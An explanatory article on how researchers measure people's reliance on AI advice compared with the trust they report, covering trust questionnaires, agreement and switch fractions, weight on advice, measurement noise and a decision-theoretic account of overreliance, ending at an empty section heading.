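# Measuring reliance on AI: what people do, compared with the trust they report

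## What is the difference between trusting an AI and relying on it?

Researchers who study how people work with artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish trust, which is an attitude toward a system, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person relies on an AI system when its output at least partly determines what the person does. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and interviews, but to measure reliance they have to observe decisions in experiments, an organisation's records or a product's usage logs. The distinction is older than chatbots and comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls.

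Two colleagues use the same chatbot. Ines says she distrusts it because she has caught it inventing facts. With a report due at five o'clock, she asks it to summarise a contract and pastes in the answer unchecked. Paul says he trusts it, but he still checks every clause in its summary against the contract because his name goes on the report. Paul would score higher on a trust questionnaire, but Ines relies on the chatbot more, so if it got a clause wrong, the mistake would be more likely to reach the client through her.

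Some people say they rely on AI even though they don't trust it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science who had a low opinion of AI's accuracy but used it heavily. One called it "terrible at math" but turned to it when stuck at two in the morning with nobody else to ask. Another knew that it made mistakes but liked being able to check things without being judged, and admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." The students trusted human teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the reliance is self-reported, since nobody watched the students do their coursework. The interviews suggest that trust and reliance might differ because the students trusted whoever they thought was competent but sought help where it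 was convenient and private.

### Trust as an attitude

The classic definition of trust comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. Someone who asks a chatbot for a limerick risks almost nothing, so the request involves hardly any trust.

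Lee and See defined trust as an attitude, whereas other researchers had defined it as an intention (the willingness to make oneself vulnerable) or as the vulnerable position a person is in after acting. They used a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They placed trust at the attitude step because many other factors can affect the later steps. A factory operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A researcher who defined trust as use would record that operator as distrustful.

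Reliance also depends on self-confidence. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of thirty ways to measure trust, draws on a theory from earlier work on factory controls that people hand a task to a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves to do it. Two people who trust a machine equally can therefore behave differently because one of them is better at the job. Busy operators may also go along with a machine because they have no attention to spare. So trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, and the two are often only loosely related. In one experiment with an automated aid, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, trust ratings and rates of following the aid's advice correlated at 0.45.

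### Delegating, following a prompt, leaving the machine on

Reliance takes several forms, which must be measured differently. In delegation, a person hands the decision to the AI before seeing its output, as when a manager lets scheduling software assign next month's shifts. In following a prompt, the person sees the output first and then acts on it, as when a doctor accepts a suggested diagnosis or a pilot responds to a warning light.

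A person can also rely on a machine by doing nothing. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The officers never had to accept a recommendation during that time, so a count of accepted recommendations would have missed their reliance on the system. Measuring reliance in such cases requires recording whether people intervene.

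Research on alarms uses "reliance" in a narrower sense. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separates compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on as normal while the alarm is silent. The distinction is useful because different faults damage the two responses. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains that frequent false alarms reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance. Someone whose smoke detector goes off whenever they make toast may ignore the alarm and still sleep soundly when it is silent, and a single score for "trust in the detector" would hide that difference.

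None of these behaviours reliably shows the attitude behind it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* treats checking a machine's work as evidence of distrust, but it also reports some evidence that operators with too little to do check routinely. Paul may check because he doubts the AI, because he has little else to do, or because his boss blames him for errors.

### The two-answer experiment

Most laboratory work on reliance uses the judge-advisor system, a design psychologists first developed to study how people take advice from each other. A participant answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. The first answer records what the person thought unaided, so the change between answers is an estimate of the advice's effect, though some people would change their minds on a second look anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments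 on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used this kind of sequential procedure.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) measured both how people used a model's predictions and how much they said they trusted it. They gave 1,994 online workers forty real speed-dating encounters each. For each encounter, the worker read about the two people, predicted whether one would want to see the other again, saw the model's prediction, and could then revise their own. At the end, the workers rated their trust in the model from one to ten. In this experiment, both measures varied with the accuracy figure that the researchers had quoted for the model.

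Two measures suit questions like these, where the answer is one of a few options. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them as follows:

- Agreement fraction: the number of final decisions that match the AI's advice, divided by the number of all decisions.
- Switch fraction: the number of decisions in which the person changed to the AI's answer, divided by the number in which the two disagreed at first.

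Suppose a bank has an experienced loan officer and a trainee each judge ten applications, with advice from the same AI.

| | Same answer as the AI at first | Different answer at first | Changed to the AI's answer | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced officer | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8/10 = 0.8 | 0/2 = 0 |
| Trainee | 2 | 8 | 6 | 8/10 = 0.8 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The officer and the trainee both end up with the AI's answer eight times in ten. The officer had already reached those eight answers and would have made the same decisions with the AI switched off. The trainee gave up six of eight judgements in favour of the AI's. A person can therefore agree with an AI often without relying on it at all, and anyone who sees only the final decisions cannot tell these two apart.

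If a person and an AI agree from the start in a share *a* of cases, and nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, the agreement fraction equals *a* + (1 − *a*) × *s*, where *s* is the switch fraction. Agreement can therefore be high even when *s* is small, provided *a* is large. In an experiment with several AI advisers at once, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an agreement fraction of 0.91 and a switch fraction of 0.56 on one task when three advisers gave the same answer. Using those averages in the formula gives an *a* of about 0.8, which suggests that most of the agreement existed before the advisers had any influence.

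*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. A participant whose own answers matched all ten of the AI's recommendations would score 1.0 on agreement but have no switch fraction, because there would be no disagreements in which to switch.

When an experiment doesn't record participants' answers before they see the AI's, researchers need other evidence of whether people followed it. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants agreed with an automated aid in 87 percent of trials, but the paper acknowledges that this figure alone does not distinguish blind agreement from good independent judgement. Participants also agreed with the aid in 71 percent of the trials where it was wrong. This suggests that they often followed it, though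 those trials may also have been hard for people to judge.

Numerical estimates need a third measure, weight on advice. It divides the distance a person moved by the distance to the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved half the distance to the advice, so their weight on advice is 0.5. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess how much a man weighed from a photograph, then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Some participants were told that the figure came from an algorithm, others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. The mean weight on advice was 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told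 it came from people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 in the algorithm group and 149 in the other.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. When the two are close, a small change in the final estimate shifts the score a lot, so a person who goes from 162 to 165 after seeing 163 scores 3. Logg and colleagues changed values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone moved halfway to the advice or from one in which half the people copied the advice and half ignored it.

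This design is hard to apply to chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a chatbot may argue for both options and recommend neither, and that a user may accept its argument while rejecting its conclusion. Influence also builds up over many turns, through framing and wording, so there may be no clean "first answer" to record. They suggest measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the user's final draft and whether the user opened the sources. Text overlap might not distinguish Ines from Paul if the summary was right and Paul kept it, but a record of who opened the contract would distinguish them.

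### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish what people say they would choose or value, called a stated preference, from what they actually do. Researchers can collect stated preferences cheaply and ask about products that do not exist yet, but respondents face no consequences for their answers. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found across two studies that people's stated preference for one source of advice did not predict whether or how they used it.

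A revealed preference is what people's choices show when the choices have consequences. In one of their experiments, Logg and colleagues had participants choose whether their own forecast or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Participants who picked the model stood to lose money if it was wrong, a consequence that ticking a box on a questionnaire doesn't have. Choices still need interpreting. When Ines pastes the summary at ten to five, she shows that she preferred a finished report to a checked one at that moment, but she reveals little about how accurate she thinks the chatbot is.

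Attaching consequences to an answer helps only if the rule is incentive-compatible, meaning that people do best by answering truthfully. Employees asked what an AI subscription is worth to them may name a low figure if they expect to pay for it, or a high one if the company pays, because neither arrangement gives them a reason to report the real value. Paying for each correct prediction works better, because participants can expect to earn the most by giving the answer they believe. Yin and colleagues paid some workers ten cents per correct prediction on top of a flat fee, and found that the bonus had no significant effect on trust. But they paid only for final predictions, as Logg and colleagues did in the weight-guessing task. Under that rule, a participant who knows that advice is coming has no financial reason to think hard about the first answer, and a careless first answer makes later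 switching look like more reliance than it is.

### Why the difference matters in practice

If trust ratings fall after a designer adds a warning to a chatbot, the designer has learned little about whether the warning works. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) notes, in a discussion of health advice, that lower trust may lead people to avoid a tool altogether instead of using it more selectively. The designer needs to know whether users now reject more of the wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. And if people use the tool for the reasons that the students gave Pal and colleagues, a message about accuracy may change their opinion of it without changing their habits.

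A staff survey that shows scepticism about AI can mislead an employer, because employees who answer sincerely can still pass on unchecked output when a deadline is close. Halving the time allowed per case may increase employees' reliance on AI without changing their trust in it. The employer could detect that increase from records of checking and correction, but not from another trust survey.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that rules on overreliance (roughly, more reliance than serves the person's goals) cannot work without precise measures of when and where it occurs. Suppose a benefits office reports that its caseworkers accept 95 percent of an AI system's recommendations. The caseworkers may be accepting them without checking, or they may be competent and would have reached the same decisions on their own. To find out, the regulator needs to know what the caseworkers would have decided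 before seeing the recommendation, at least for a sample of cases.

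## How well do trust surveys predict what people do with AI?

People's answers to trust questionnaires usually predict only weakly how much they rely on a machine. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between how much people said they trusted an automated system and how much they used it or followed its advice. The average was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At that level, differences in reported trust account for about 2 percent of the variation in reliance (0.15 squared). Some experiments have found correlations as high as 0.67, though, and poor measurement of behaviour probably explains part of the weakness elsewhere.

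### Trust between people

Economists faced the same problem earlier when studying trust between people. Surveys had long asked respondents whether most people can be trusted. To see how people act, economists often use the trust game. One player receives some money and may send part of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to give back. If the experimenter triples the money, a stranger who is sent £10 receives £30, and the sender gains only if the stranger returns more than £10. The amount sent measures trusting behaviour, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness.

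*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) combined a survey with two experiments. Standard survey questions about trust predicted trustworthy behavior much better than trusting behavior. An earlier version of the work, *What is Social Capital?* (1999), reported that some of the Harvard undergraduates who took part were persistently more trusting than the rest but did not say so in surveys. Perhaps people who wonder whether strangers are honest start from what they would do themselves, in which case the question measures the respondent's own honesty.

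A later study, *Self-reported & revealed trust* (Sofianos, 2022), compared answers to an established personality questionnaire with choices in a trust game that the same players repeated with no fixed end. The answers did predict the choices, as long as trusting was part of an equilibrium strategy, meaning a way of playing that nobody could improve on alone. If a game will probably end soon, a selfish partner will keep the money, so even a trusting person has good reason to send nothing. When the game is likely to continue, trusting can pay, so people with different attitudes may make different choices. Sofianos also concluded that earlier comparisons had lacked questions about other people's intentions.

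Behaviour in such games also changes from day to day. In *Variability in repeated economic games*, 275 people played 16 trust games every two days for three weeks and filled in a questionnaire on social trust. Their answers stayed stable while their play varied. The answers were still related to their average play over the three weeks, and to their play in the first session alone.

### Trust in automation

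Patton's average of 0.15 includes only studies that measured trust with a questionnaire and dependence (her word for reliance) by what people did. The dissertation lists 25 such correlations, from studies published between 1992 and 2022. They range from −0.23 to 0.71. Eight are negative, meaning that people who reported more trust relied on the system slightly less. The 0.71 comes from an experiment with six participants. In the largest study, with 360 participants, the correlation was 0.30 for a system that did less of the work and 0.09 for one that did more.

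The average could be too high, because researchers are more likely to report a correlation when they find one. Patton had to leave out many papers that measured both trust and behaviour but did not report enough information to relate the two. One paper in the table gave the correlation for one kind of reliance, where it was significant, but not for another, where it was not significant. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also describes the average correlation across people as quite low.

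Patton found a somewhat stronger relation between trust and monitoring. People who trusted a system more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. She suggests that eye movements may therefore be the best behavioural measure of trust, but the evidence for this is thin. The figure is an unweighted average of three correlations. Two come from one study of 35 people, and the third, which is the strongest, comes from a study of six.

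All these correlations compare people with each other, so they show whether Paul, who trusts the chatbot more than Ines does, also relies on it more. A company that has just improved its chatbot wants to know instead whether everyone's reliance will rise along with their trust. Patton and Wickens looked at experiments in which researchers varied how often a machine was right. Both trust and reliance rose with accuracy, but the trust ratings rose twice as fast. If the same holds for chatbots, a company that sees a large jump in trust ratings after an upgrade should expect a smaller change in what users do.

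In one experiment, people's reliance on an automated aid changed but their reported trust did not. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), online participants judged whether each of 300 images was mostly blue or mostly orange, and saw the aid's advice after giving their first answer. For half the participants, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50 percent (chance level) to 100 percent. For the others, it fell from 100 to 50. Participants rated their trust 31 times during the experiment. The ratings stayed level in both groups, but the switch fraction (how often people changed to the aid's answer after disagreeing with it) gradually rose in one group and fell in the other.

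The drift was small, at two or three percentage points per block of 50 images. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but neither group's trend was significant by itself. Holland and colleagues also excluded 59 of the 139 people they recruited, because those people's first answers were so inaccurate that they were probably not trying. The experiment shows that reliance can change when reported trust does not, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens.

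### Recent experiments with AI advice

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 online participants to imagine working in a university's student support office. The participants read the records of fifteen real students, including their grades, family background and tuition debts, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also gave a prediction for each student, which the researchers had set to be right in eleven cases and wrong in four. About half the participants had to make an initial prediction before seeing the AI's. After the last case, everyone filled in a trust questionnaire.

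Reported trust correlated at 0.25 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35) with the agreement fraction, which is the share of final answers that matched the AI's. Among the 146 participants who answered twice, it also correlated at 0.25 (0.09 to 0.39) with the switch fraction. Trust therefore accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in behaviour. Participants who said they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but followed it about as much as the others did, so someone who saw only the questionnaire might have thought they were more cautious. The participants' decisions had no consequences and their pay was a flat £3, so a person who distrusted the AI lost nothing by following it.

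*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, found that neither of two trust questionnaires predicted any measure of how aviators used automation. Seventeen active-duty military aviators each completed four sessions on a simulator that made them do several tasks at once, and they could use automation for four of the tasks. One questionnaire measured their general tendency to trust technology, and the other, given after each session, measured their trust in this automation. The researchers recorded how long the automation was on, how often the aviators turned it on unprompted, and how often they did so when the system suggested it.

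Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a "belief-behavior gap", but 17 people are far too few to establish one. In a sample of that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true correlation were 0.25, as in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, a study of 17 people would miss it about five times out of six. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require roughly 120 people. Testing each aviator in four sessions helps a little, because trust in the automation could change between sessions, but it is not equivalent to testing 68 people. The data are compatible with anything from no relation between trust and use to a fairly strong one.

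*The Dynamics of Trust in XAI* (Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 360 participants, after some training, judged whether each of twenty mushrooms was edible or poisonous, or delegated the decision to an AI without seeing its answer. They gained points for correct decisions and lost points for wrong ones, and the researchers told them that the result could change their pay by up to £2. Participants delegated 35 percent of the decisions, although most of them said afterwards that they tended to trust the AI. They misclassified 44.8 percent of the mushrooms they judged themselves, while the AI misclassified about 20 percent of those delegated to it.

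The paper treats this as proof that reported trust and trusting behaviour differ substantially. But a position on a trust scale and a share of delegated decisions have no common unit, so they are hard to compare directly. A manager who trusts an assistant completely may still hand over only a third of her work, and participants here may also have delegated less because they wanted to stay in control. It is more informative to compare participants with each other. Those who delegated more also reported more trust afterwards, but the sums of squares in the paper imply that delegation accounted for only about 1 percent of the remaining variation in trust. Even this small relation may have arisen because delegating affected trust, rather than the other way round, since people who delegated found out straight away whether the AI had been right.

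### Experiments that found a stronger link

The best evidence in favour of trust questionnaires comes from a simulated ship-steering task. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports two experiments in which students used an automated aid, which was usually right, to avoid a collision. The first produced the correlation of 0.45 mentioned earlier, which is also one of the 25 in Patton's table. In the second, 56 students used a similar aid, and half of them also saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation. The correlation between trust and following the aid was 0.59 in that group and 0.67 in the other.

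The paper still calls the relation relatively weak, since most of the variation in behaviour remains unexplained. That standard is severe, because a questionnaire that explained 45 percent of the variation in how far employees follow an AI, as a correlation of 0.67 implies, would be very useful to an employer. The small size of the groups is a better reason for caution. With 28 students in each, the true correlations could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.8.

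| Study | People | Behaviour | Correlation with reported trust | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | 298 | Agreeing with the AI | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Spillner and colleagues | 146 | Switching to the AI's answer | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| *Transparent systems, opaque results*, first experiment | 72 | Following the aid | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
| Second experiment, confidence shown | about 28 | Following the aid | 0.59 | 0.28 to 0.79 |
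| Second experiment, confidence hidden | about 28 | Following the aid | 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.83 |

The students also rated their trust after the task, in a short questionnaire that asked whether they had followed the aid's advice. Someone who remembers following the advice may conclude that they must have trusted it. To show that trust predicts reliance, researchers have to measure trust before reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a design in which participants report their trust after each decision, and the researchers test whether the rating is related to accepting the AI's advice on the next one.

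Feedback may explain why the correlations were higher here than in the student-support experiment. The students steering ships saw a score after every scenario, so they could learn how good the aid was and adjust both their trust and their behaviour. The participants predicting dropouts were told only at the end how many of their answers were right. The ship task also had forty scenarios rather than fifteen cases, which gives a more stable measure of how each person behaves. Timing cannot explain the difference, because participants in both experiments rated their trust at the end.

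Short questionnaires can also detect real differences between systems. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, describes a three-question trust scale whose scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The scores also predicted how far people intended to rely on the system, but those intentions were self-reported too. The review warns that a trust score alone cannot show whether someone has good judgement.

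### How noisy measures weaken a correlation

A weak correlation between trust and reliance can mean that people do not act on their attitudes, or that researchers have measured trust or reliance badly. Suppose a participant disagrees with the AI only three times. Her switch fraction can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and one moment of inattention changes it by a third. If she repeated the experiment the next day, she might score quite differently even though her attitude and habits were the same.

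Statisticians call a measure reliable if it gives similar scores when the same people take it again. (This has nothing to do with the reliability of a machine.) Reliability runs from 0, when differences between people's scores are pure luck, to 1, when they are all genuine. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

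Unreliable measures make the observed correlation between trust and reliance weaker than the true one, an effect known as attenuation. If the true correlation is 0.5, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.30. Trust would then appear to account for 9 percent of the variation in reliance, when the real figure is 25 percent.

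A reliability near 0.9 is realistic for a good questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* cites a scale of dependency on generative AI that scored 0.87 when people took it twice. Behaviour is often harder to measure reliably. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, participants agreed with the AI 73.3 percent of the time, and the standard deviation between them, a measure of how widely they differed, was 12.5 percentage points. If every participant had had the same 73.3 percent chance of agreeing in every case, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11.4 points over fifteen cases. Some cases were surely easier than others, which would make the role of chance smaller. Even so, the agreement rate may have been a poor measure of lasting differences between participants, and no questionnaire can predict differences that are mostly due to chance.

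The switch fraction was somewhat better. Judging by the averages in the paper, the participants who answered twice disagreed with the AI in roughly six of the fifteen cases. With so few chances to switch, the measure's reliability was about 0.55 by a rough calculation. If the questionnaire's reliability was 0.9, correcting for the unreliability of both measures would raise the correlation from 0.25 to about 0.35. The interval would widen in the same proportion, from 0.09 to 0.39 before correction to about 0.13 to 0.55 after it.

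Some correlations remain low even after correcting for noise. Correcting Patton's average of 0.15 using the reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 raises it only to 0.25. Behaviour is also not always that noisy. In *Should we trust measures of trust?*, Cloléry, Hollard and colleagues (2022) had people repeat the measurements and found that noise made up at most 15 percent of the trust-game measure. If that means a reliability of 0.85, noise in the game would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 only to about 0.46. Researchers can find out how noisy their own measure is by having participants do the task twice, or by comparing their behaviour in one half of the cases with the other half.

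Whether to correct the figure for noise depends on its use. A psychologist studying whether attitudes shape habits should correct it. An employer using one questionnaire to predict who will accept the AI's next mistake should use the uncorrected figure, because the questionnaire is noisy and the next decision will also depend partly on luck.

### Why answers and actions diverge

Questionnaires often ask about AI in general, but people rely on it case by case. A person may think that AI makes too many mistakes and still correctly believe that it can convert ounces to grams. *Adjust for Trust* notes that earlier studies found no relation between people's general tendency to trust and their reliance on AI help. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants rated both their trust in a model and how much they had relied on it. In the trials where they switched to the model's answer, their trust ratings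 were 5.51 percent higher and their reliance ratings 33.11 percent higher. Both measures are self-reports, and the paper explains the pattern only qualitatively, but the difference suggests that people answer a question about trust differently from a question about what they have just done.

Self-confidence also affects how much people use automation, and a questionnaire that covers only trust doesn't measure it. In a warehouse-management experiment, Patton found that participants used automation more when their trust in it was high and their confidence in their own ability was low.

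Workload can also make people's behavior differ from their reported trust. The army aviators followed the system's prompts to turn on automation more often when their mental workload was higher, and this result was statistically much stronger than anything the study found about trust. Patton describes an experiment in which people under a heavier workload reported less trust in an automated task, which would suggest closer monitoring, but they looked at it less. The evidence on workload is mixed, though. In another experiment that Patton reviewed, a heavier task load changed neither trust nor reliance, although people again spent less time watching the automated task.

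Convenience can have the same effect without time pressure, as it did for the students Pal and colleagues interviewed. Their low opinion of AI's accuracy was probably sincere, but it would have been a poor predictor of their behaviour because they did not use the tool mainly for its accuracy.

People may sometimes not notice that AI has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people in the United States four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, and asked how likely they would be to buy each one for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and a last time after seeing the other source. The researchers made some summaries positive and some negative, and measured each source's influence by how far the rating moved in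 its direction immediately afterwards.

Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in only 15.6 percent of cases. In 27.8 percent of cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had changed their purchase rating more. They ranked the summary higher although the reviews had changed their rating more in only 4.8 percent. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much the summaries influence them.

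Ratings stopped at five, which may also explain part of this result. A shopper who starts at three, reads a glowing summary and moves to five cannot go any higher after reading four glowing reviews. The summary then accounts for all the measured influence, even if the reviews would have had the same effect had they come first. The summaries were much more influential when people saw them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants also ranked the sources only by helpfulness, and a source can sway people without being helpful. Still, they had some idea of what had moved them, since the sources they ranked higher tended to have more influence, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25. Wang and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, and nobody spent any money, so the safest conclusion is that people who call an AI summary unhelpful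 may still have been influenced by it.

People may also misreport their behaviour on purpose. An employee whose colleagues see AI as a shortcut for lazy people has a reason to say she rarely uses it, even in an anonymous survey if she doubts that it is anonymous. Researchers call this social desirability bias. If 80 of 100 employees use AI and a quarter of those users deny it, a survey will show 60 users. In a company whose managers have told everyone to adopt AI, employees may instead overstate their use.

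Underreporting can make trust and reliance look more closely related than they are. In an office where scepticism about AI is respectable, the same people may exaggerate their distrust and play down their use. Their survey answers may then show a strong correlation between trust and use, while the correlation between their trust answers and software records of their use may be much weaker. A correlation between two sets of survey answers is therefore poor evidence that a trust questionnaire predicts behaviour.

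### What opinion polls measure

Opinion polls about AI are even less directly related to behaviour than the questionnaires in these experiments. Participants in an experiment rate a system they have just used, while poll respondents often give an opinion on "AI", which may make them think of chatbots, job losses, faked videos or the companies that make the technology. A person can worry about all of these and still ask a chatbot to draft a letter without being inconsistent.

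Suppose 70 percent of adults say they distrust AI and 60 percent say they used a chatbot in the past week. Those figures add up to 130 percent, so at least 30 percent of adults must have given both answers. The overlap could be as high as 60 percent, in which case every user would distrust AI. The two totals do not show the actual overlap, or whether people who distrust AI are less likely to use it. To show either, the pollster has to publish how the same respondents answered both questions.

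Even then, the poll would measure use, not reliance. Someone who asked a chatbot for a limerick counts as a weekly user, and so does someone who followed its advice about a medicine. Ines and Paul would both report using AI daily at work, although only Paul checks what the chatbot gives him. A question about trust would wrongly rank Paul as more reliant than Ines.

A poll with a good sample can show how worried the public is about AI, whether people want stricter rules, and how these opinions change over time if the wording stays the same. Polls can also give a rough idea of how many people have adopted a tool, if respondents are willing to admit using it.

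Pollsters could get closer to measuring reliance by asking about a particular occasion, such as "The last time you asked a chatbot about your health, did you check the answer anywhere else?", instead of "Do you trust AI?" Some researchers have built whole questionnaires about behavior. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes one by Hou and colleagues that separates reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative ways of solving problems with generative AI. Its developers tested it on more than 2,500 sets of responses. Such a questionnaire would probably classify Ines and Paul correctly if they answered honestly, but it depends on what people remember and are willing to admit, and Ines might not recall skipping the contract at ten to five or might prefer not to mention it.

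## When does reliance become overreliance?

Researchers usually say that people overrely on an AI when they accept its wrong advice and underrely on it when they reject its right advice. Appropriate reliance then means accepting all of the right advice and none of the wrong advice. These definitions are easy to apply in an experiment where the researchers know the answers, but they depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which people may have had no way of knowing when they decided.

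Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by whether the AI's advice turned out to be right, which they call outcome-graded reliance. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world may be unlucky, but that doesn't make choosing the doctor a mistake. Similarly, an AI might give identical advice on two loan applications with identical details, and one borrower might repay while the other defaults. Judged by outcome, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although nothing distinguished them beforehand. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the person's strategy, which should be to accept the AI's advice when the AI is more likely to be right than the person is, and to reject it otherwise.

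People can also have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance and still do poor work. Fok and Weld imagine Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. Its explanations let them be certain when it is right, so they accept only its correct answers and solve the other images themselves. Using the AI raises Avery's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent and Blake's from 50 to 55 percent.

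### A contradiction in the usual definition

People who work with an AI often do worse than the AI would have done alone. This suggests that they underrely on it, since they would have scored higher by accepting all its advice. Yet when researchers classify the mistakes in these experiments, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues point out this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

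This is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. A trainee loan officer predicts whether applicants will repay, and she disagrees with an AI about 100 of them. Fifty are easy cases with long credit histories, and the AI is right in 45 of them. The other 50 are hard cases with short histories, and the AI is right in only 20. There are only two possible answers, so the trainee is right whenever the AI is wrong. She can tell easy cases from hard ones, but within each type she can't tell when the AI is right. She follows the AI in 40 easy cases and 30 hard ones.

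| Strategy | Right in 50 easy cases | Right in 50 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Always follow the AI | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Follow it only in easy cases | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| The trainee (40 easy, 30 hard) | 37 | 24 | 61 |
| Best way to follow it 70 times (50 easy, 20 hard) | 45 | 26 | 71 |

The trainee scored 61, four fewer than the AI alone, so she seems to underrely on it. But 22 of her 39 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, and 17 came from rejecting right advice. She accepted 63 percent of the AI's wrong answers (22 of 35) and rejected 26 percent of its right ones (17 of 65), so she also seems to overrely.

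To resolve the contradiction, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. Their definitions, with the trainee's figures, are:

- Reliance level: how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, here 70 percent.
- Rational baseline: the expected score from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is better. Here it is 65.
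- Rational benchmark: the ideal decision-maker's expected score, 75. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 50 of the 100 cases, so the appropriate reliance level is 50 percent.
- Reliance loss: the benchmark minus the best possible score at the person's own reliance level. For the trainee, this is 75 − 71 = 4 points.
- Discrimination loss: the best possible score at that reliance level minus the person's actual score. For her, this is 71 − 61 = 10 points.

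Guo and colleagues then divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline. The gap here is 10 points, so the trainee's losses become 0.4 and 1.0. This division lets researchers compare experiments that use different tasks and scoring.

On this account, a person overrelies when their reliance level is above the appropriate level. The trainee overrelies, at 70 percent instead of 50, but this accounts for only 4 of the 14 points she is missing. The other 10 are due to poor discrimination, meaning she follows the AI in the wrong cases.

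The distinction matters to whoever trains her. If her manager told her to trust the AI less, and she followed it in only 50 cases with the same proportion of easy to hard, her score would fall to about 54. If she followed the AI every time, her score would rise to 65. She should follow the AI less often only if she also learns to pick the right cases. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a step to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

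The ideal decision-maker would also count as more underreliant than the trainee by the usual rates, even though the ideal decision-maker uses the best available strategy. That strategy rejects 20 of the AI's 65 right answers, or 31 percent.

A gap between actual and appropriate reliance can also be harmless. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right in every case, all reliance levels produce the same score. Guo and colleagues therefore measure how many points a person loses rather than how far their reliance is from the ideal level.

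### Three experiments reanalysed

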